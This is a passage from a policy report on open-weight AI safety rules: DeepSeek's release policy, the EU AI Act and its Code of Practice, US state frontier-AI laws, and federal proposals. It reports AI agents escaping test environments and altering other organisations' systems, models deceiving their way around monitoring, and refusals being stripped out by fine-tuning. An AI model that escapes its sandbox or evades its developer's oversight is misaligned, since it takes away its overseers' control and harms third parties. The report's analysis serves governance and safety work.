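- a statement confirming that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, which names the risk areas covered, summarises the results, including any from outside testers, and gives the main conclusions and the reasons for the release.

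The last item is new for DeepSeek and the most valuable. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the company had tested its models for such risks internally. Unlike their American competitors, Chinese companies generally didn't announce the results of such tests, so readers of a DeepSeek model card from that period couldn't tell an untested model from one that had done badly.

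The list doesn't include the model's level in each area, the margin below the red lines or the models DeepSeek used for comparison. A company could satisfy it with this invented sentence: "We assessed the model in all four risk areas and found the risks acceptable." Another invented example would give readers far more information: "With no filters, the published weights completed 52 of 100 cyberattack tasks on 1 February, compared with 48 for the strongest open-weight model and 70 for the strongest closed one. We rated the model L2 for cyberattacks and L1 in the other areas. Our committee approved the release because the model failed every task that required a complete attack."

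The second version also stays meaningful when rivals advance, because it gives the date and the scores. A model rated L2 in February 2027 might be less capable than one rated L1 in December 2027, so someone comparing only the labels could rank them in the wrong order.

DeepSeek keeps its record of the safety margin internal and, according to ChinaTechNews, has not committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. DeepSeek could publish the size of the margin and the uncertainty in the estimate while leaving out details that would help an attacker.

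The policy also counts licence and acceptable-use terms among its safeguards for open weights, and 程 reports that these terms cover harms in all four areas. But DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. If DeepSeek keeps using that licence unchanged, a separate list of forbidden uses would have little force against someone who downloads the weights.

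DeepSeek says that after a release it will follow public reports and research about its models and take complaints at a published contact address. If safety results are worse than expected, the company will look for the cause and adjust its training data, training methods or detection systems. People with private copies get these fixes only with the next version.

### What developers have tested and published so far

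OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both made this kind of decision about open-weight models, and their work can be compared with what DeepSeek has promised.

| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Thinking Machines, Inkling | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the model in the tests | Refusals removed, then trained for biology and hacking | Refusals removed | Guardrails on the service switched off |
| Main comparison | OpenAI's "High" level and existing models | Existing open-weight models | The strongest open-weight model, frontier models and red lines |
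| Results for the public | Detailed scores | Conclusions, without the scores | A summary of results and the reasons for release |
| What the company keeps to itself | The numerical thresholds | The scores behind the conclusions | The safety margin |

OpenAI's tests were the most demanding, while DeepSeek's policy covers more kinds of risk and applies to every future release. All three companies withhold the figure that would show how close the model came to failing. A developer that combined OpenAI's tests with DeepSeek's obligation to explain each release would tell the public much more than any of them does now.

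Most developers have published far less. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released in recent years by nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for 3.6 per cent of them (about 31 models). This share probably makes current practice look somewhat worse than it is, because a company may release a dozen sizes and variants of a model and test only the largest, and because the 857 include older models that could do little harm. The share also does not count tests that companies ran but kept private.

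The reviews by Paskov and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting families of models rather than single files, and they also found little published evidence. Both cover companies from several countries, so the shortage isn't limited to China.

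## European Union rules for open-weight models

Unlike DeepSeek's own policy, which the company can change at any time, the European Union's AI Act legally binds every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act calls such a company the model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), putting weights online for download counts as placing a model on the EU market. If a developer uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the platform, is the provider.

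The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's guidelines show how it intends to apply the Act, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much computation. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk and gives its provider extra duties.

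### What an open licence removes

The duties in this table apply by default to every provider of a general-purpose model, except that only providers based outside the EU need a representative. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act remove three of these duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model carries systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
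|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Falls away | Applies |
| Information for companies that build the model into products | Falls away | Applies |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| A public summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| An authorised representative in the EU | Falls away | Applies |

The technical documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model, and the results. The developer doesn't have to publish this documentation, but the AI Office can ask for it. The information for product makers should help a bank, for example, understand a model's abilities and limits before building a customer assistant on it. The representative gives the authorities a contact inside the EU.

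The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required because published weights don't reveal what a developer trained on, or whether it respected the wishes of authors who had reserved their rights. The *Code of Practice* (Oliver, Bommasani, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to these duties that independent experts drafted for the Commission, also calls for technical safeguards against outputs that copy protected works. Only safeguards stored in the weights can prevent such outputs from a downloaded copy. Under the Code, developers should also forbid copyright infringement in their terms of use, but developers of openly licensed models only have to warn users against it in the documentation.

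### Conditions on the licence and the release

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have such a user threshold, so those models don't qualify even though their weights are public. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which has none of these restrictions.

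The guidelines are less clear about lists of forbidden uses. One paragraph rules out restrictions on use, except requirements to credit the developer and pass the model on under comparable terms. A later paragraph allows safety terms if they are proportionate to a significant risk and don't single out particular groups. A ban on developing weapons would probably meet those conditions, but a long acceptable-use policy that also forbids merely unwelcome uses might not. A developer that adds such a policy could therefore lose the exemption, even though it can hardly enforce the policy against people with private copies.

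The developer also can't charge for the model. Charging includes making the model free for academic use but not commercial use, and requiring users' personal data for anything other than security. A company can sell optional services, such as API access, and still qualify for the exemption if the same weights are free to download. The exemption doesn't apply while paid access is the only option, so a developer that launches a model as a paid service and publishes the weights a month later has the full set of duties for that month.

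To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also publish the weights, the model's architecture and information about its use. That information must cover the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what somebody needs to build it into a product. The exemption thus requires a short model card, though the guidelines' minimum doesn't include a refusal rate or any safety test results.

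### Whether the exemption is justified

The Act gives two reasons for the exemption: open models support research and economic growth, and publishing the weights and accompanying information already makes a model transparent. The EU's own work provides some evidence for the second reason. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) relays a Politico report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers. The Centre did not need to negotiate special access with the developers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing several Chinese models.

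The exemption also helps people who would struggle with the paperwork. Without it, a university group in Canada that publishes a small translation model might have to find and pay a representative in Europe, and might keep its weights private instead.

The case against the exemption is that weights are a poor substitute for some of the documents it removes. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on downloaded weights, but they can't discover tests that the developer ran and never mentioned, which the AI Office could learn about from the technical documentation. A product maker such as a bank may have to repeat tests the developer has already run if it receives only a list of capabilities and limitations. The Commission may also find it harder to pursue a foreign developer over the remaining copyright duties if the developer has no representative in the EU.

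These objections are strongest for large companies. A business that sells a hosted version of its model will normally have test records, and giving them to the AI Office on request would take little work. The Act treats such a business and a doctoral student the same way if their models are below the systemic-risk level. Limiting the exemption to small and non-commercial developers would keep most of its benefits and lose less information.

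### Where systemic risk begins

An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from anything in the table. The exemption relies on transparency, and letting everybody inspect a dangerous ability doesn't make it less dangerous. Publishing the weights can increase the risk. The *Code of Practice* lists a model's release strategy and how easily people can remove its guardrails among the possible sources of systemic risk.

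Heron, the invented model with 70 billion weights, shows how to check the threshold. A common estimate of training compute for a model that uses all its weights on every word is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

If Heron's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error in estimates, and Heron would stay below the 10²⁵ threshold even if the true figure were that much higher. Training the same model on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would exceed the threshold, which could be before training started.

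Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger one. The small model could therefore be more capable than its compute figure suggests. The Commission can address this by designating a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category because it doesn't match the most advanced models. This argument could become important for open-weight developers, whose models usually trail the best closed ones by months. The Commission says that "most advanced" isn't a fixed level, so a model that would have counted as advanced in 2025 may not in 2027. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards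 such as filters, however good, don't remove a model from the category, which is sensible for weights that people can run without them.

The experts who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to identify the most advanced models.

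### Evaluation and the model report

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Providers that sign the safety and security chapter commit to detailed methods for meeting these requirements. Other providers have to show that their own methods are adequate.

A developer can do the most important testing before it publishes any weights, but the duty to evaluate lasts for the model's life. After release, the Code requires lighter tests at points the developer has set in advance, and a new full assessment whenever the developer's report to the AI Office is due for an update. An open-weight developer can run these later tests on its own copy of the weights. Under the Code, testers should get at least as much capability out of a model as the attackers in their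 risk scenarios could, for example by fine-tuning it. They should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For an open-weight release, this suggests testing similar to OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because a realistic attacker can retrain the model. Switching off a service's filters, as DeepSeek's policy requires, would not be enough by itself.

Under the Code, qualified outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

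The Code requires safeguards to hold up well enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Its examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, cleaning the training data and keeping the weights private at first. A developer about to publish weights can't rely on the filters, and can rely on refusals only while they survive fine-tuning, which they rarely do for long. If the remaining safeguards don't make the risk acceptable, the Code doesn't allow the release.

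The developer explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, which contains much of what readers of public model cards miss:

- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and with what safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold
- all evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
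- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- the system prompt, and the limitations of each safeguard.

The report remains useful after the weights are released because it covers the model's abilities and the developer's decision. But the public may see little of it, since signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details.

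The report's timing is a weakness for open-weight models. Developers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market, though the Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late. That developer must still send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Thousands of people may have downloaded the weights before the AI Office learns of a problem from the full report. Requiring the full report several weeks before release would give the Office time to object.

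Developers must update the report if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as an incident or a better evaluation method. An open-weight developer can update its report even though it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. For example, it might report that a new fine-tuning method has restored knowledge the developer thought it had removed from the model. This would warn the AI Office and inform the developer's next release.

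### Security that ends with publication

The Code's security rules apply to weights that the developer keeps private. Developers must encrypt them, restrict who can access them and keep a register of every device that stores them. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them.

The Code also exempts a model from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights are public. Suppose a company's closed model completes 44 of 100 dangerous tasks and a downloadable model completes 47. A thief who wanted those abilities would do better to download the second model. If both completed 47, the company would still have to protect its own, because the exemption covers only inferior models.

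A closed model may be worse at hacking than the best open-weight model but better at biology, and the Code doesn't specify whether such a model counts as inferior. The cautious reading is that it doesn't, because a thief could still benefit from its stronger biology capabilities. DeepSeek avoids this problem by comparing models separately in each risk area.

As open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exemption, so one developer's careless release could reduce the security that other companies must provide for their own models. The exemption also covers measures that have little to do with theft, such as checking training data for signs of sabotage. A hidden backdoor could harm users of a weak model as easily as users of a strong one.

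The end of the security commitment leaves a smaller gap after publication because the Code's security measures mainly cover unreleased weights. Signed hashes would help protect users if an attacker replaced the file on a download page, but the measures don't include signing published weights.

### Monitoring, incidents and recall

The Code's monitoring duty is flexible enough for an open-weight developer to meet, since it requires "appropriate" monitoring. The Code's examples include reporting forms, rewards for finding flaws, contact with researchers, and searches of forums, software repositories and known malware. Developers that run their own service must also monitor the model there. None of these methods reveals what people do on private copies, so a developer can meet the duty and still know little about how people use its model.

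Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. Publishing the weights provides most of that access, including access to the model's written reasoning. But the Code also asks for access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which a developer may have good reason not to publish. OpenAI, for instance, kept its modified gpt-oss private. A developer could instead let selected evaluators use such a version on its own servers.

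It is unclear how long developers must monitor an open-weight model. The Code requires monitoring until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. A closed model is retired when its developer stops serving it. The Code doesn't make clear whether an open-weight model is retired if its developer deletes the download page while other platforms still offer the weights.

Developers must report severe disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a criminal uses a private copy to attack a hospital and nobody identifies the model, the developer never has to report the attack.

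To limit such gaps, the Code requires developers to check police reports, the media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and people who modify the models to report incidents. The developer must later analyse the causes, including the inputs that led to the harm and how the safeguards failed. If a private copy was involved, the developer depends on the user or the police for this information, and the Code requires only what the developer can establish to the best of its knowledge.

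Reducing the risk after an incident is even harder for open-weight developers, because attackers can keep the old version of a model after the developer releases a corrected one. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. Until then, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The Code does not specify whether releasing a corrected version is enough to end those updates.

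The Commission's strongest power has the same limit. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could make the developer of an open-weight model stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would remain.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

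According to the guidelines, someone who modifies a published model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the version of Heron that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take about 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The threshold is nearly 17,000 times higher, so a modifier would have to train Heron on about 5 trillion more tokens to become its provider.

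When the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For Heron, the first figure corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, which is about 63 times lower than the limit would be if the original compute were known. Developers can spare modifiers this lower limit by stating the training compute in the model card.

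Someone who becomes a provider by modifying an existing model has documentation and copyright duties only for the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55.

The high limit protects the many people who adapt models for harmless purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will not bring these duties. But compute is a bad measure of how much safety a change removes. A person can remove a model's refusals with a few dozen examples, or with no training at all, and publish the result while staying far below the limit. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", which leaves the Commission room to treat such a change as significant because of its effect on systemic risk. The FAQ leaves less room, since it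 says modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass that figure.

In practice, the original developer's risk assessment has to cover modifications that take little compute. The guidelines support this reading, because they justify the modifier's duties by saying that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change, but a developer can easily foresee that somebody will remove its model's refusals.

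### Labels under Article 50

Article 50 sets transparency rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the outputs in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose it. These rules started to apply in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

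The EU AI Act exempts many open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. A company that publishes a free image generator with its source code must therefore build in a feature that marks the images as AI-generated. Users can delete the code that adds the mark, so the company can meet this requirement and still be unable to promise that every image from a modified copy will carry it.

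When a developer publishes only the weights, the duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product, because a model without an interface or other software isn't yet a system. If a bank builds an assistant on Heron and offers it under its own name, the bank has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI and mark what the assistant writes. Heron's developer can make the marking easier by supplying a watermarking tool, but somebody who runs the weights privately with ordinary software still gets unmarked text.

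### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

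OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). All of these except Anthropic have published the weights of at least one model. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information because it will know less about how they comply.

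The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. An open licence doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary, so these companies could include open-weight developers.

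Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, which the Commission didn't name. Since most leading Chinese developers publish weights, at least one open-weight provider has probably received a request, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. The tests by the Joint Research Centre and ENISA are research and don't mean that the Commission suspects the developers of those models of breaking the law.

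The steps that name specific companies concern closed models. On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If developers can miss incidents on computers they control, the AI Office can expect reports to reveal far less about privately run copies of open-weight models.

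Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests and that formal investigations were possible. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the Commission had neither established a breach nor imposed a penalty, and the Commission has announced neither since. The article also described a dispute over whether the Act covers incidents during tests of models that aren't yet on the market. That question won't arise for published weights, which are on the market from the day people in the EU can download them.

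Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not to OpenAI's gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025.

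## United States and Chinese rules for open-weight models

The United States has no national law comparable to the EU's AI Act, so its binding rules for powerful models come from the states. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first of these laws to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

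### Who the state laws cover

The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

None of the laws exempts open-weight models. The RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate (2026), makes exceptions only for academic research at universities in the state and for public research bodies such as the Empire AI consortium.

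The compute threshold may exclude many open-weight models. Heron, the invented model with 70 billion weights, would need about 238 trillion training tokens to count as a frontier model, nearly 16 times the 15 trillion in the earlier example. Many of the largest open-weight models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which keeps their training compute low for their size. A model with a trillion weights that used 40 billion of them for each word would need more than 400 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore publish a model that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk without having any duties under the state laws.

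AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account the views of the open-source community and others.

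Someone who fine-tunes a published frontier model doesn't normally become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used. As in the EU, usually only the original developer has duties.

### Publishing weights counts as deployment

Developers must make most of their public disclosures when they deploy a model. All three laws define deployment as making a frontier model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers putting weights online.

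The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can send the weights to outside testers before launch without triggering these duties. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also excludes access given mainly for research. A company might argue that this covers weights published under a research-only licence. That argument would be weak if anyone could download the weights, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

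A frontier developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

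A frontier developer below the revenue limit can therefore publish weights without reporting any safety results. It also does not face the laws' main fines, which apply only to large developers.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how the developer reviews its safeguards before deployment. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A developer couldn't simply take its framework offline, as DeepSeek reportedly did with its risk policy.

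| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | None |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
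| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed ownership statements. These lists should show which open-weight developers consider themselves covered.

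### Statements that could mislead a downloader

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A statement is allowed if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

This rule could apply to model cards that describe only the developer's service. Suppose a large developer publishes a model's weights with a card that states, "Our filters block requests for help with biological weapons," but doesn't mention that the downloaded model will answer those requests. A state attorney general could argue that the card misleads the public about the risk from the release. The laws don't address this case directly, so a cautious developer would also report test results without the filters.

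The laws also limit a common defence of open releases, that similar information is already available. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes such information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". To use this exclusion, a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a competitor's open-weight model that gives the same answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek both compare new models with existing open-weight ones. Under these laws, such a comparison can inform a developer's judgement but can't by itself take a danger outside the definition.

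### Which duties a developer can still perform

A transparency report remains useful after release if it describes the weights, and the developer can publish a new one with each corrected version. The developer must still follow its safety framework, although any filters or account checks in it protect only the developer's own service. The framework's section on securing weights covers unreleased weights, so it no longer applies once anyone can download the model.

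Incident reporting is much harder. The laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
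- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a criminal removes the refusals from a downloaded model and uses it in a hospital attack that kills three patients, and the developer learns of the attack from the police. If the licence allowed modification, the criminal's change to the weights doesn't count as unauthorised. The harm is below the catastrophic level, and the criminal never lost control of the model. The developer would therefore probably have nothing to report in any of the three states. The EU's *Code of Practice* gives developers ten days to report a death.

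The fourth category hardly applies to private copies, because the developer has no controls or monitoring there for the model to evade. Even in a clear case, the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to believe it happened. If a threat to others continues after a death, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The Illinois audit is easier to carry out for an open-weight developer because it examines the company rather than copies of the model. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and published what it had to, and can see unredacted documents. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

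Such an audit could reveal how a company decided to publish weights, which outsiders can't learn from the weights. But audits happen once a year, so the auditor may not look at a release until months after people have downloaded it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. The Act doesn't specify when that period ends for published weights, which others may still share after the developer removes its download page.

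### The federal government's position

US federal policy has so far favoured monitoring open-weight models over restricting them. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew.

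The Trump administration created a review programme for AI models in 2026 but excluded American open-weight models. The White House showed companies a testing framework on 4 August, according to American press reports relayed by China's state news agency in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026). The framework followed a June executive order that allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. It covers closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities, which companies submit voluntarily. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

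The exclusion may make little difference as long as the best open-weight models trail the closed ones in hacking, since most open-weight models wouldn't meet the test for advanced abilities anyway. People familiar with the framework said open-weight models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their abilities, but by then the weights could already be public.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of which have published weights. Auditors can examine a decision to publish weights as readily as a decision to launch a service, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

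Open-weight AI has no special federal status in the United States. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

### Proposals aimed at Chinese models

Much of the pressure for federal action concerns models from China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects evidence of security problems in the code these models write. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

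These results give companies a good reason to test a model with realistic instructions before using its code. They don't show that anyone planted the flaws, and the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

The administration has also accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that companies that steal intellectual property this way could face sanctions. By mid-October, the government had not responded by adding Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). American companies need a licence to supply certain technology to organisations on that list, but a listing doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading a company's weights. Z.AI has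 been listed since January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu, yet Hugging Face used the company's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

In November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering a milder plan, which would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries the report, gives Airbnb as an example because its customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it wasn't clear how much support it had. Two House committee chairs are separately investigating the use of Chinese models at companies including Airbnb and DoorDash.

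A rule like this could work for open-weight models because a company knows which model it runs, even when the model's developer doesn't know who uses it. But the rule would tell customers little about safety. Airbnb could run Qwen with strict filters while another company ran it with none, and both would publish the same disclosure. The government would also have to decide how to treat derivatives such as Composer 2, a model in the coding tool Cursor that Cursor's maker built on a version of Kimi.

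### The July 2026 letter

Several technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026, while officials were considering sanctions and some members of Congress wanted a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories that day. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google weren't among them. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. CBS News later reported more than 70, including Google.

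The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control. Their best argument against a ban is that defenders need models that they can run and adapt themselves and that are as capable as the attackers' models. Hugging Face's investigation supports this argument.

They also argue that being closed doesn't make a model safe. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* quotes their warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If most of the economy relied on a few closed models, one failure could affect many users at once. Open-weight models have a similar weakness when many products share the same base model.

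Many signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Dell sell computing services or equipment. Their arguments may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. The letter argues mainly against prohibition, so somebody could agree with every point in it and still want developers to test a model before publishing its weights.

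Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open weights may well hinder work on safeguards. His company's experience offers some support, since it used blocked requests and account records to find the research platform that was evading its restrictions. But independent researchers discovered the weaknesses of tamper-resistant training by attacking published weights. Openness seems to help researchers study built-in safeguards, while a closed service helps its operator improve filters and monitoring. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because cheap open-weight models compete with Claude.

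### Equal reviews for open and closed models

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) accepts that a ban on open weights would be a terrible idea but objects to exempting them from safety reviews. MacCarthy's example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less strictly just because its weights would be public.

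Opponents reply that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This answer is weak because a fine-tuned closed model usually stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss would have supported his case better, because the testers removed the model's refusals before measuring what it could do.

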